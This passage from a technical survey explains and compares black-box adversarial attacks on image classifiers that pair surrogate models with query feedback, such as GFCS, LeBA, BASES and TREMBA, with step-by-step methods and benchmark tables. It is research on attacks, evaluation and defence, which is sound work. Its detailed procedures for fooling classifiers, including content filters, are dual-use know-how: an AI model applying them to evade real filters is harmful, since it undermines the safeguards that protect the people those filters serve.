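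4. After a success, return to step 1 with all surrogates available again. After a failure in both directions, go on to the next surrogate.
5. When no surrogate is left, draw a random mixture of class-score gradients, as in SimBA-ODS, and try it in both directions. Repeat with new mixtures until one raises the loss, then return to step 1.

The attack stops when the target model misclassifies the input or the query budget runs out. For targeted attacks, Lord and colleagues replace the difference between two scores with the logarithm of the target class's probability.

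GFCS removes a surrogate from the list after it fails because retrying the same gradient on an unchanged image would give the same result. SWITCH accepts bad steps for the same reason. GFCS keeps only improvements, so without step 5 the attack would end at the first image where no surrogate gradient helps. When Lord and colleagues removed step 5, with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, the success rate against Inception-v3 fell from 98.6% to 38.25%. Most successful attacks use the mixtures rarely or not at all, but many of the others depend on them.

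### Why the mixtures cut the search to 1,000 dimensions

For small changes to the image, a surrogate that turns 268,203 pixel values into 1,000 class scores behaves like a matrix with 1,000 rows, where each row is the gradient of one class's score. A small step d changes the score of class k by the inner product of row k with d. If d is perpendicular to every row, no surrogate score changes to a first approximation, so the surrogate provides no basis for trying d.

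For example, a surrogate with four pixel values and two classes might have the gradient (1, 0, 1, 0) for its "cat" score and (0, 1, 1, 0) for its "dog" score. Changing only the fourth pixel value affects neither score. A step along (1, 1, −1, 0) also leaves both scores unchanged, because its effects on each score cancel. Two of the four dimensions therefore have no effect on the scores, and only mixtures of the two gradients are useful to query. Weights of 0.5 for the cat and −0.8 for the dog give the mixture (0.5, −0.8, −0.3, 0).

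The surrogate's 1,000 gradients span at most 1,000 dimensions of pixel space, leaving out at least 267,203. The subspace they span is called the coimage of the gradient matrix. If the target model's gradient lay entirely within this coimage, with no direction favoured, a random direction from the coimage would have a typical alignment with it of √(1/1,000), or about 0.032, compared with 0.0019 for a random direction in pixel space. If the coimage held only a tenth of the gradient's squared length, the typical alignment would be 0.01, still about five times better than in pixel space.

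The loss gradient in step 2 is itself a mixture, with a weight of 1 for the runner-up, −1 for the leader and 0 for every other class. In the small example it is (−1, 1, 0, 0). Both stages of GFCS therefore search the same space, and the attack cannot leave it. If the target model responds to something that no surrogate responds to, GFCS can use its whole query budget on useless mixtures, whereas SWITCH-RGF would eventually find a useful direction. Adding surrogates enlarges the space, to at most 4,000 dimensions with four. Lord and colleagues also suggest replacing the SimBA-style fallback with a gradient estimate based on ODS directions, although this would make the attack more complicated.

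The coimage has at most as many dimensions as the classifier has classes, so it has at most ten on CIFAR-10. For a filter that only separates allowed from forbidden images, it has at most two, so random mixtures would add little to the loss gradient. GFCS therefore suits ImageNet classifiers, which have 1,000 classes, better than it would suit many classifiers with fewer classes.

Much of the surrogate's benefit comes from recomputing the gradient at the image under attack, so a fixed list of directions does not work as well. Lord and colleagues built a fixed list by collecting gradients at many images and extracting the patterns that explain most of their variation. SimBA with this list did no better than SimBA with a standard set of smooth wave patterns, and GFCS, which recomputes the gradient, was far more efficient than both.

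### A surrogate corrected by the answers

The attacks described so far use each answer only to decide whether to keep one step, and they leave the surrogate unchanged. Each answer also gives information about the target model, which an attacker could use to make the surrogate more like the target. LeBA, the "learnable black-box attack" of Yang and colleagues, does this during the search.

The search, called SimBA++, alternates between two kinds of step. Every twentieth step is a short transfer attack on the surrogate, which uses momentum and smoothed gradients to make the result transfer better. The other steps resemble SimBA, except that the attacker picks each pixel with a probability proportional to the size of the surrogate's gradient there. The attacker then blurs the change into a small patch, tries adding and then subtracting it, and uses the target model's output to choose the sign.

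After 24 queries, LeBA updates the surrogate. Suppose one patch lowered the target model's probability for the true class from 0.60 to 0.57. The logarithm of the probability fell by 0.051, which measures the slope of the target model along that patch. The surrogate's gradient predicts a change for the same patch, say a fall of 0.09. The two models may differ in overall steepness, so LeBA first multiplies the measured change by a running estimate of the ratio between them. With a ratio of 3, the surrogate should have predicted a fall of 0.154. Its slope along this patch is too shallow, and training steepens it. The loss for this correction is

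backward loss = mean of (predicted change − ratio × measured change)²

A second term, the forward loss, brings the surrogate's probabilities closer to the target model's. Yang and colleagues found that both losses help, and that the backward loss helps more. The backward loss contains a gradient, so minimising it requires second derivatives of the surrogate, and the update takes more computation than in ordinary training.

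Twenty-four query answers determine the slope along at most 24 patches in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The update can help only if correcting those slopes also improves the surrogate elsewhere, through the weights that all parts of the image share. Yang and colleagues report that it does, and that the corrected surrogate also helps with new images. LeBA therefore has a training mode, which updates the surrogate, and a test mode, which freezes it. In test mode, LeBA is SimBA++ with a better surrogate. Lord and colleagues trained LeBA on 1,000 separate images before testing it, so a median query count over the test images excludes the queries used for training.

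Updating a surrogate can also make its adversarial examples transfer less often. Suya and colleagues retrained theirs on images from earlier attacks, labeled by the target model. On handwritten digits, retraining on images from NES raised the share of targeted examples that transferred from 60.6% to 77.9%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 65.6% to 33.4% with images from NES, and to 8.6% with images from AutoZOOM, another query-only attack. Suya and colleagues suspect that images from one attack are too similar for a model to learn much from them about natural photographs. LeBA instead learns from changes in scores, which carry more information than labels.

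**Contract And Conquer.** The attack in Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, relies on retraining more heavily and comes with a proof of success. It needs only the winning label from the target model, although it can also use probabilities. The attacker needs no pretrained surrogate but does need a pool of images. From 10,000 random ones, the attacker selects the 299 closest to the image under attack and has the target model label them. Together with the image itself, this sets the query count at 300 before the first attempt. Then the attack goes round in a loop:

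1. Train a small network, ResNet-18, on all the labelled images.
2. Find an adversarial example z for this network by a white-box attack.
3. Query the target model with z. If the model gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, stop.
4. Otherwise add z, with the target model's label, to the training images. Shrink the search region to a ball around z whose radius is t times the distance between z and the previous candidate, where t is slightly below 1. Return to step 1.

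The proof uses the shrinking distance. After enough rounds, two successive candidates lie so close together that the surrogate cannot give them different labels. The surrogate has learned the target model's label for the earlier candidate, so it gives the later one the same label. But the later candidate fools the surrogate, so this shared label is wrong, which means that the earlier candidate had already fooled the target model. The number of rounds this takes is at most about

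ln(δγ/ε) / ln(1/t)

where δ is the L-infinity budget, γ limits how fast the surrogate's probabilities can change, and ε is half the smallest lead that its top class must have on every training image.

The guarantee holds only if the white-box attack in step 2 succeeds in every round, inside an ever smaller region, against a surrogate that has just learned the correct label at the region's centre. The proof implies that if the target model keeps classifying the candidates correctly, the surrogate eventually has no adversarial example left in the region. The lemma therefore shows that, within a fixed number of rounds, either the target model errs or the attack on the surrogate fails, as it must when the target model has no adversarial example within the budget.

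Chistyakova and Pautov give no values for γ or ε, but their other settings allow a rough check. They use t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125, and their ImageNet budget is 500 queries, of which 200 remain after the initial labelling. Two hundred rounds are enough for the guarantee only if γ/ε is below about 60. Since ε cannot exceed 0.5, γ would have to be below 30. GoogLeNet's error on the panda photograph, after a change of only 1/255 per pixel value, implies a γ of at least 145. A surrogate that steep would need about 360 rounds even with the largest possible ε. The attacker also computes ten candidates per round, and if each uses a query, only 20 rounds remain. The method may well succeed in far fewer rounds than the bound, but its success within 500 queries is then an experimental result, because the proof does not guarantee it.

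Training the surrogate adds computation. Each round makes 100 passes through the labelled images, and the whole procedure starts again for the next image.

### Weights over many surrogates

An attacker with many surrogates can leave them all unchanged and adjust how much each one counts. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, call their version BASES. Its core is a "perturbation machine", a white-box attack that minimises a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

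w₁ · loss₁ + w₂ · loss₂ + … + w_N · loss_N

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Each set of weights produces a different adversarial image, usually one that fools all the surrogates. The attack uses queries to search for weights whose image also fools the target model. With 20 surrogates, the search has 20 coordinates instead of 268,203, and only 19 of the 20 are independent because the sum is fixed.

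BASES starts with equal weights on the surrogates and queries the target model with the resulting image. If the attack fails, the attacker picks one surrogate and makes two copies of the weights, one with that surrogate's weight raised by a fixed amount and one with it lowered by the same amount. Each copy is rescaled to add up to 1. With three surrogates and a change of 0.1 to the third, the two copies are (0.30, 0.30, 0.39) and (0.37, 0.37, 0.26). The perturbation machine generates an image from each copy, and the attacker queries the target model with both. The attacker keeps the weights whose image has the lower loss on the target model, then repeats the process with the next surrogate.

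Going once through 20 surrogates takes 40 queries after the first. Cai and colleagues report an average of about three queries for targeted attacks on ImageNet, which is just enough to send the first image and adjust one weight. A typical attack therefore ends long before the search has tried most of the weights, so much of the success must come from the ensemble's first image. For untargeted attacks, which take one or two queries on average, BASES is close to a pure transfer attack.

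With a single surrogate, BASES has nothing to search, since the only possible weight is 1. It needs a fairly large and varied collection of surrogates. This is easy to assemble for ImageNet, where dozens of pretrained networks are free to download, but for a private task the attacker might have to train all of them. BASES also fails if no weighting yields an image that fools the target model, for instance because the surrogates share a weakness that the target lacks. Unlike GFCS, it has no other source of directions. Each query also takes a lot of computation. If the perturbation machine takes ten steps, adjusting a single weight with 20 surrogates requires 400 gradient computations.

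### A learned generator or distribution

The perturbation machine solves an optimisation problem for every query. An attacker can do most of this work in advance by training a network that produces adversarial changes directly. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, train such a generator in two parts. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder D turns z into a change to the image:

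change = ε · tanh(D(z))

The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so no pixel value can move by more than the L-infinity budget ε. During training, the generator learns to fool the surrogate on a large set of images, which requires no queries to the target model.

The attack, TREMBA, first encodes the new image as z, decodes z and sends the altered image to the target model. If this fails, TREMBA runs NES on z instead of on the pixels. It draws several random neighbours of z, decodes and queries each, and moves z towards those that did better. Each query therefore tests a change similar to those that fooled the surrogate during training. Huang and Zhang argue that this captures patterns from the whole training set, whereas a surrogate's gradient describes only the area immediately around one image and can be misleading.

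Compression alone does not explain the benefit. AutoZOOM also searches a short code, but its decoder is trained only to reconstruct ordinary images. According to Huang and Zhang, AutoZOOM sometimes does worse than NES, which searches the pixels directly.

TREMBA requires the most preparation of the attacks here. For ImageNet, Huang and Zhang used four surrogates and 49,000 of the 50,000 validation images to train the generator, and kept the last 1,000 for testing. Lord and colleagues point out that a targeted attack requires a separate generator for every target class. The tanh formula also limits TREMBA to L-infinity budgets, so an attacker with an L2 budget would have to redesign it. The search can only find changes that the decoder can produce, so if none of those fools the target model, more queries will not help.

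CG-Attack, published in 2022, replaces the single code with a probability distribution. A conditional normalising flow, an invertible network, turns Gaussian noise into changes suited to a given image. The attacker trains the flow on surrogates and keeps its weights fixed when attacking the target model, using queries to adjust only the Gaussian distribution that the noise is drawn from. The attack can therefore adapt to some differences between the surrogates and the target without relearning the whole distribution, but it assumes that the flow's mapping holds for both.

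Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, adapt the generator. They treat the attack on each image as a separate task and reason that experience with some images should help in attacking others, because similar changes often work on different images. They train their generator, MCG, on many simulated attacks on a surrogate, so that it needs only a little further training to adapt to a new image. During the real attack, the attacker first trains the surrogate to match the target model's outputs, then uses the updated surrogate to retrain the generator. The attacker also uses data from a few earlier attacks on the same target model.

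MCG is mainly an addition to other attacks. It can supply the starting image for a random search or the distribution from which a sampling attack draws its candidates. It depends on the images having something in common. The first few images used against a new target model benefit least because there is no history yet, and an attacker who wants to alter only one image gains little from the part of the method that learns across attacks.

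### The surrogate's loss as a first guess

A gradient describes how a surrogate's loss changes near one image, but the attacker can compute that loss for any image without querying the target. Bayesian optimisation can make use of the surrogate's whole loss function. It keeps a statistical model of an unknown function, usually a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every point. It queries the point that looks most promising given both, then updates the model. Without prior knowledge, the estimate starts out flat. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses the surrogate's loss as the starting estimate instead.

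The attack then needs queries only to estimate the difference between the two models. Suppose an altered image has a margin loss of 0.20 on the surrogate, and a query shows that its loss on the target model is 0.30. The attack raises its estimate for very similar images by about 0.10, but still uses the surrogate's loss for images far from any it has queried. If the difference between the models varies slowly across images, a few queries correct the estimate for a wide range of them.

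If the difference is as irregular as the target model's loss, the surrogate saves no queries and can misdirect the search. The attack therefore multiplies the surrogate's loss by a coefficient and adjusts it based on the query results, much as P-RGF adjusts its λ. The attacker needs a surrogate but no training run. Standard Gaussian processes slow down as data accumulate, because the computation for each exact update grows with the cube of the number of queries, so the method suits small query budgets best.

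### What each attack requires

| Attack | Needed beforehand | What the queries do | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid attack (Suya and colleagues) | One or more surrogates | Test the transferred image, then run a query-only search | None |
| Subspace Attack | Several surrogates, possibly weak ones | Weight one surrogate gradient per pair of queries | None, or training on a small dataset |
| SWITCH | One surrogate | Choose between a gradient and its opposite | None |
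| SimBA-ODS, GFCS | One or more surrogates; many classes help | Accept or reject each step | None |
| LeBA | One surrogate that the attacker can retrain | Accept or reject steps and correct the surrogate | Optional training on other images, which costs queries |
| Contract And Conquer | A pool of images | Label about 300 images, then test candidates | Training from scratch for each attacked image |
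| BASES | A varied collection, such as 20 surrogates | Adjust one weight per pair of queries | None, but heavy computation per query |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and tens of thousands of images | Search the generator's short code | One generator, or one per target class |
| CG-Attack, MCG | Surrogates and training images | Adjust a distribution or a generator | One long training run |
| Bayesian optimisation | One surrogate | Correct the surrogate's loss | None |

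## Authors' experiments on undefended image classifiers

Most of the evidence that combined attacks need few queries comes from the papers that introduced them. In a typical experiment, the authors pick a few undefended public classifiers, run their own attack and several older ones on the same images, and compare success rates and query counts. This can show which attack is more efficient when the attacker sees every score and has a surrogate trained on the same data as the target model, but not how often a real attacker would be in that position. The authors also choose the settings for all the attacks, including their rivals', and these choices greatly affect the results.

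### The GFCS comparison

Lord and colleagues attacked VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, using 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per target model, about twice the usual number. The attacks were untargeted and used the usual L2 budget and a limit of 10,000 queries. One round used ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, and another used four surrogates (VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2).

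The table gives the median number of queries with the single surrogate, with the success rate in brackets. ODS-RGF, which Tashiro and colleagues proposed alongside SimBA-ODS, is a version of RGF that probes along the same kind of directions as SimBA-ODS.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) |
| SimBA-ODS | 117 (99.45%) | 91.5 (99.65%) | 275 (95.10%) |
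| ODS-RGF | 44 (99.95%) | 33 (100%) | 77 (99.95%) |
| SimBA++ | 30 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 59 (99.4%) |
| LeBA | 8 (100%) | code crashed | 27 (99.45%) |
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |

GFCS has the lowest median query count on all three targets, but on Inception-v3 it failed on 28 of the 2,000 images, whereas ODS-RGF failed on one. LeBA comes close to GFCS, though only after training its surrogate on 1,000 other images. Square Attack appears only in the paper's plots of success rate against query count, where GFCS leads clearly at low query counts.

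The low medians also reflect how far each query can move the image. GFCS takes steps of length 2, so an attack that ends after four queries has moved the image by at most 8, compared with a budget of 12.3 for ResNet-50. At least half of the ResNet-50 images therefore needed no more than two-thirds of the allowed change.

With four surrogates, GFCS's median query count on Inception-v3 halved to 9 and its success rate rose to 99.40%. ODS-RGF did not benefit from the extra surrogates. Its median stayed at 77 on Inception-v3 and rose from 33 to 44 on ResNet-50, probably because ResNet-152 matches ResNet-50 more closely than most of the four surrogates do.

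### Removing the fallback or the feedback

Lord and colleagues also ran GFCS without its fallback, the random mixtures, on all three targets:

| Success rate | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate, no fallback | 58.55% | 75.90% | 38.25% |
| One surrogate, full GFCS | 99.90% | 99.85% | 98.60% |
| Four surrogates, no fallback | 98.65% | 96.50% | 80.20% |
| Four surrogates, full GFCS | 100% | 99.95% | 99.40% |

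A good set of surrogates can remove most of the need for the fallback, at least on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With a single surrogate, the attack succeeds on between a quarter and three-fifths of the images only because of the fallback. In attacks that needed both parts, the fallback's mixtures typically used about ten times as many queries as the surrogate gradients.

With one surrogate, removing the fallback did not change the median query counts for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, because the attack succeeded on more than half of the images using the gradient alone. The median on VGG-16 was 6 queries at success rates of both 58.55% and 99.90%, so it does not show how many queries the harder images needed.

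The SWITCH experiments let readers separate the effect of the surrogate from that of the query feedback. Ma and colleagues attacked a WRN-28 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 1.0, using 1,000 images and a ResNet-110 surrogate. They also ran one version that followed the surrogate's gradient without switching to the opposite direction, and another that kept the switching but replaced the gradient with a random vector.

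| Direction | Switches sign on feedback | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradient | No | 80.5% | 39 |
| Random vector | Yes | 81.8% | 751 |
| Surrogate gradient | Yes | 97.3% | 139 |

The attack failed on nearly a fifth of the images when it used only query feedback or only a surrogate model, and on under 3% when it used both. Feedback helped even more on harder targets, raising the success rate from 25.6% to 98.6% against a DenseNet-121 on TinyImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet.

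The version without switching has the lowest mean, 39 queries, only because the average leaves out its failures. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the means become about 1,980 without switching and 405 with it. The mean for SWITCH-RGF, which succeeded on 99.4% of images with a mean of 638, becomes about 690. Yang and colleagues object to leaving failures out because an attacker cannot know beforehand which images the attack will fail on.

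### Settings and images

Lord and colleagues reran two of the older attacks with different settings and found that much of the apparent progress between methods disappeared. P-RGF received the default step length and number of probes from ODS-RGF, and SimBA-ODS received steps ten times as long as its default. The median query counts with one surrogate changed as follows:

| Attack | New setting | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
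|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | ODS-RGF's defaults | 128 → 48 | 62 → 16 | 282 → 90 |
| SimBA-ODS | Steps of 2 instead of 0.2 | 117 → 15 | 91.5 → 11 | 275 → 36 |

Most of the difference between ODS-RGF and P-RGF came from default parameters rather than from better search directions, which had seemed to explain it. Changing the defaults cut ODS-RGF's lead on Inception-v3 from 205 queries to 13. On ResNet-50 it reversed the order, with P-RGF needing 16 queries and ODS-RGF 33.

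The same correction shrinks GFCS's lead. On VGG-16, GFCS needed about a twentieth as many queries as SimBA-ODS when SimBA-ODS used its default step length, but two-fifths as many when it used the longer one. At the default of 0.2, moving an image a distance of 8 takes at least 40 successful queries, however good the directions are. Lord and colleagues chose GFCS's step length on separate images and kept it fixed for all three targets, so they did not tune it to the test. They also gave the competing attacks better settings than those attacks' own papers had used, which makes the remaining advantage of two to three times fewer queries than SimBA-ODS fairly convincing.

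Implementation errors can also distort a comparison. Some of the older code passed gradients without rescaling them between surrogates that take 224 by 224 pixel images and an Inception-v3 that takes 299 by 299 pixel images. Lord and colleagues fixed this for every attack and replaced some unusual image preprocessing in the LeBA code.

The choice of test images can affect the query count more than the choice of attack. Yang and colleagues ran SimBA++ against Inception-v3 on two sets of 1,000 ImageNet images. It averaged 295.7 queries on the first set and 183.0 on the second, or 38% fewer. On the first set, LeBA used 18% fewer queries than SimBA++. Comparisons within one experiment avoid this problem, but comparisons that use query counts copied from another paper do not.

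### Surrogates against query-only search

Lord and colleagues argue that a surrogate is probably necessary for query counts as low as those of GFCS, because GFCS far outperformed SimBA with fixed lists of directions. SimBA did best with directions extracted from surrogate gradients (SimBA-PCA) and with the smooth waves of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which require no surrogate. It did worse with patterns that capture how photographs vary, and worst with single pixels.

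This is weak evidence that query-only attacks cannot match those that use a surrogate, because every fixed list in the test ran inside the SimBA loop. Square Attack searches differently and does much better than SimBA. Yang and colleagues compared it with LeBA on the 1,000 images that Cheng and colleagues used, with an L2 budget of 16.37, a limit of 10,000 queries and ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table gives the mean number of queries over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets. The P-RGF results are for the version that also uses coarse patterns.

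| Target model | Square Attack | P-RGF | SimBA++ | LeBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 352 (99.4%) | 637 (99.0%) | 296 (99.2%) | 244 (99.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | 401 (99.8%) | 271 (99.3%) | 187 (99.9%) | 179 (99.9%) |
| VGG-16 | 142 (100%) | 393 (99.8%) | 166 (99.9%) | 146 (99.9%) |
| Inception-v4 | 476 (98.3%) | 914 (98.3%) | 420 (98.3%) | 347 (98.7%) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 670 (94.9%) | 1,365 (93.6%) | 555 (95.8%) | 514 (96.6%) |

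Square Attack needed fewer queries than P-RGF on four of the five targets, although it uses no surrogate. LeBA needed 23% to 55% fewer queries than Square Attack on four targets and slightly more on VGG-16. Its largest advantage was on ResNet-50, a smaller model from the same family as the surrogate.

On Inception-v3, periodic transfer steps account for about two-thirds of LeBA's reduction in queries, although the transfer attack alone succeeded on only 49% of images. Plain SimBA with smoothed patches needed a mean of 875 queries. Choosing pixels by the size of the surrogate's gradient reduced this to 725, adding the transfer steps reduced it to 296, and retraining the surrogate reduced it to 244. Retraining did not always lower the mean. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the mean was 337 before retraining and 338 after it, although the success rate rose from 98.7% to 99.1%.

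MCG allows an even more direct test, since it can supply the starting image for Square Attack and leave the rest of the search alone. Yin and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 0.05, a limit of 10,000 queries and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. These are their untargeted results on ImageNet:

| Target model | Square Attack, mean / median | With MCG, mean / median |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73 / 26 | 32 / 1 |
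| VGG-16 | 83 / 28 | 25 / 1 |
| WRN-50 | 136 / 68 | 60 / 1 |
| Inception-v3 | 211 / 64 | 124 / 24 |

Success rates were 99.4% or higher throughout. A median of 1 query means that the generator's first image fooled the target more than half the time, so on most images the attack was effectively a transfer attack. Yin and colleagues trained the generator and tested the attack on separate photographs from the same ten ImageNet classes. An attacker with images from all 1,000 classes would need a more general generator, which these experiments didn't test.

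However, the surrogate and the generator do not seem to need training on the same classes as the target. Yin and colleagues also trained both on CIFAR-10 and attacked models trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes. Against a ResNet-18, MCG still reduced Square Attack's mean query count from 104 to 48.

### Targeted attacks

Differences between attacks are larger when the attacker must reach a particular wrong class. Lord and colleagues tested targeted GFCS on 1,000 images with random target classes and four surrogates. They compared it only with SimBA-ODS because the public code for P-RGF did not support targeted attacks. GFCS still performed considerably better, but more than half of the images now needed the fallback at least once, so the surrogate's loss gradient was less reliable than in untargeted attacks.

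Cai and colleagues reran GFCS to compare it with BASES on 1,000 images with preassigned target classes. They limited the L-infinity perturbation to 16/255 and allowed 500 queries, but stopped BASES after 50. GFCS and BASES used the same 20 surrogates. For TREMBA, they used the published generators, which its designers had trained with four surrogates. The table gives mean query counts and success rates.

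| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 92 (89.2%) | 70 (90.5%) | 100 (85.1%) |
| GFCS | 101 (89.1%) | 76 (95.2%) | 86 (92.9%) |
| BASES | 3.0 (95.9%) | 1.8 (99.4%) | 1.8 (99.7%) |

BASES uses all 20 surrogates for every query, whereas GFCS may use 40 queries on failed gradients before it switches to its fallback method. Cai and colleagues' graphics card took about 18 seconds to prepare one BASES query.

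DenseNet-121 assigned the target class to 75.5% of the first images BASES produced, which use no feedback from the target model. To measure what the search over weights adds, Cai and colleagues continued from the failed images with Square Attack instead, allowing up to 500 queries. This raised the total success rate to 83.8%, compared with 99.4% for BASES. Both attacks started from the same images, so the difference is due to the search.

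The number of surrogates also matters. In a smaller test with 100 images, BASES succeeded on 98% against DenseNet-121 with ten surrogates and on 100% with 20. Two failures in 100 are consistent with a true success rate from about 93% to 99.8%, so this test doesn't show whether 20 surrogates work better than ten on that target. Attacks with only four surrogates were clearly less successful on all three targets.

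The ten surrogates included DenseNet-161, which is a larger version of the target, and the full set of 20 included models related to all three targets in the table. Cai and colleagues also saved the images that BASES produced while attacking VGG-19 and tried them in sequence on six other models, using only the labels that these models returned. The attack succeeded almost every time on five of the six. On the sixth, a vision transformer called ViT-L/16, the success rate was only 63%, even though the surrogates included a smaller transformer of the same type.

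The choice of target class also affects the result. Against DenseNet-121, BASES needed 1.02 queries on average when the target was the class the model already ranked second. When the target was the class ranked last, the average was 2.20 queries and 3% of the attacks failed.

With a single surrogate, targeted attacks still need many queries. MCG reduced the mean query count of targeted Square Attack by only 19% to 32% on the four ImageNet targets, and the medians were still between 519 and 868. SWITCH needed a mean of 1,241 queries for targeted attacks on the TinyImageNet DenseNet-121, compared with 3,735 for plain RGF, but it succeeded on 74.7% of images, while RGF succeeded on 87.6%.

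The reported performance of a competing method can depend heavily on who runs it and how, as TREMBA's results show. Yin and colleagues retrained TREMBA with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. It reached 91.1% success on VGG-16, with a mean of 2,493 queries, but only 13.3% on Inception-v3. In the BASES experiments, TREMBA had four surrogates and a budget of about 0.063. It needed a mean of 92 queries on VGG-19 to reach nearly the same success rate that Yin and colleagues reported on VGG-16.

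### New baselines and newer targets

Work from 2026 has improved the query-only attacks that a combined attack has to beat. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, which trains two small models during each attack. One generates changes to the image and the other predicts how well they will work, so the attacker can refine the changes many times between queries. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images and an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

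| Attack | Inception-v3, mean / median | ViT-B/16, mean / median |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 1,567 / 1,021 | 1,154 / 690 |
| Square Attack | 221 / 31 | 204 / 102 |
| RIBA | 239 / 66 | 311 / 79 |

RIBA and Square Attack both succeeded on more than 99% of images. RIBA had the lower median query count on ViT-B/16, a transformer. Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's starting pattern, which its designers chose for convolutional networks, suits transformers less well.

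Krone and colleagues did not test any combined attack, but their figures make MCG's improvement over Square Attack look smaller. Yin and colleagues had measured a median of 64 queries for Square Attack on Inception-v3 with the same L-infinity budget, about twice the 31 that Krone and colleagues found, though the images and their resolution differed. The 24 queries that MCG needed are a large improvement on 64 but a modest one on 31.

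A larger weakness appears with newer target models. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) reran MCG, CG-Attack and DifAttack with a limit of 100 queries per image. DifAttack trains a network to separate an image's adversarial features from its visible ones, then uses queries to adjust only the adversarial features. The targets included an older convolutional network (ResNet-50), a modern one (ConvNeXt), two transformers (Swin and DeiT) and MambaVision, which is based on state-space models, a different design for processing sequences.

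| Success rate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | DeiT | MambaVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | 82.6% | 49.4% | 23.8% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| CG-Attack | 44.0% | 22.2% | 19.5% | 16.3% | 13.4% |
| DifAttack | 46.7% | 17.2% | 23.9% | 25.4% | 17.2% |

The low limit helps explain why these rates are so far below those in the earlier papers, but it cannot explain the drop from left to right, because it was the same for every target. The surrogate may explain some of that drop. The original MCG experiments used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and if Song and colleagues kept it, their result on ResNet-50 reflects an unusually close match between surrogate and target.

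Song and colleagues compared these attacks with their own method, which had the highest success rate on every target. Their method uses an image editor to change the background, weather or materials in a photograph and has no perturbation budget, so its success rates are not comparable with those in the table. The three older attacks can still be compared with each other, and all three did much worse on the newer architectures than on ResNet-50, the kind of network researchers had used to argue for combined attacks.

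## Independent benchmarks: is the gain due to query feedback or to similar surrogates?

A combined attack uses both a surrogate and the target model's scores. Finding out which makes it efficient requires comparing it with query-only attacks, which lack the surrogate, and with transfer attacks, which lack the scores. Three re-evaluations each make part of this comparison, and their results seem to conflict. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng and colleagues compared combined attacks with query-only ones and ranked the combined ones first. Suya and colleagues found that a query-only attack given the same number of surrogates as a combined attack needed about a tenth as many queries. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared combined attacks with simpler ones that use the same surrogates, and found that refining the attack with queries adds little or nothing.

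### Surrogates added to query feedback

Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query-based attacks in one shared codebase, which removes many of the implementation differences that distort comparisons between papers. Some of the attacks receive scores and others only labels. The score-based attacks account for 988 evaluations, each testing one attack against one target model in one setting. Each setting is either targeted or untargeted and has either an L2 or an L-infinity budget. The benchmark used six target models for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, and five of the 14 were adversarially trained. It used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class.

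Among the score-based attacks, those that combine surrogates with query feedback did best as a group, with high success rates and few queries. MCG came first in both targeted and untargeted attacks, and P-RGF was close behind. The group also includes Subspace Attack, CG-Attack and BASES. Square Attack was the best of the random searches, and SignHunter, which estimates only the sign of each gradient component, was the best of the query-only methods that estimate gradients. The combined attacks also kept high success rates when the perturbation budget was very small. This is expected in theory, because a small budget requires a well-aligned direction, and random probing needs many queries to find one.

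The paper plots this ranking for one target, ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and leaves the full tables to an online leaderboard. The plot may therefore overstate how well P-RGF performs in general. Yang and colleagues found that P-RGF needed more queries than Square Attack on four of five targets. The exception was ResNet-50, where the surrogate was a larger model from the same family.

Chance in the selection of images is a smaller concern. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, again one per class, and the attacks ranked in the same order each time, while success rates and query counts varied little. Yang and colleagues had seen one attack's mean query count fall by 38% between two sets of the same size, probably because the two sets were chosen differently. A larger concern is that Zheng and colleagues' benchmark is not fully independent, since its corresponding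 author, Baoyuan Wu, also co-wrote the papers on MCG and CG-Attack.

The ranking is good evidence that a surrogate helps an attacker who already receives scores, but it doesn't show whether scores help an attacker who already has surrogates, because the query-only attacks in the comparison had none. Zheng and colleagues also tested 30 transfer attacks, but they used different images and ranked these attacks separately. The best pairing of two transfer methods applied varied transformations to the image and used several surrogates together. Without query feedback, it succeeded in 78.5% of untargeted L-infinity attacks, averaged over the target models, so feedback could raise that average by at most 21.5 percentage points.

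### The same resources for the query-only attack

Suya and colleagues object to comparing an attack that uses surrogates with one that uses none, as Tashiro and colleagues did with ODS-RGF and plain Square Attack. They consider Hybrid-Square a fairer comparison for ODS-RGF. It has four surrogates and runs Square Attack only on images where the transfer attack fails.

| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
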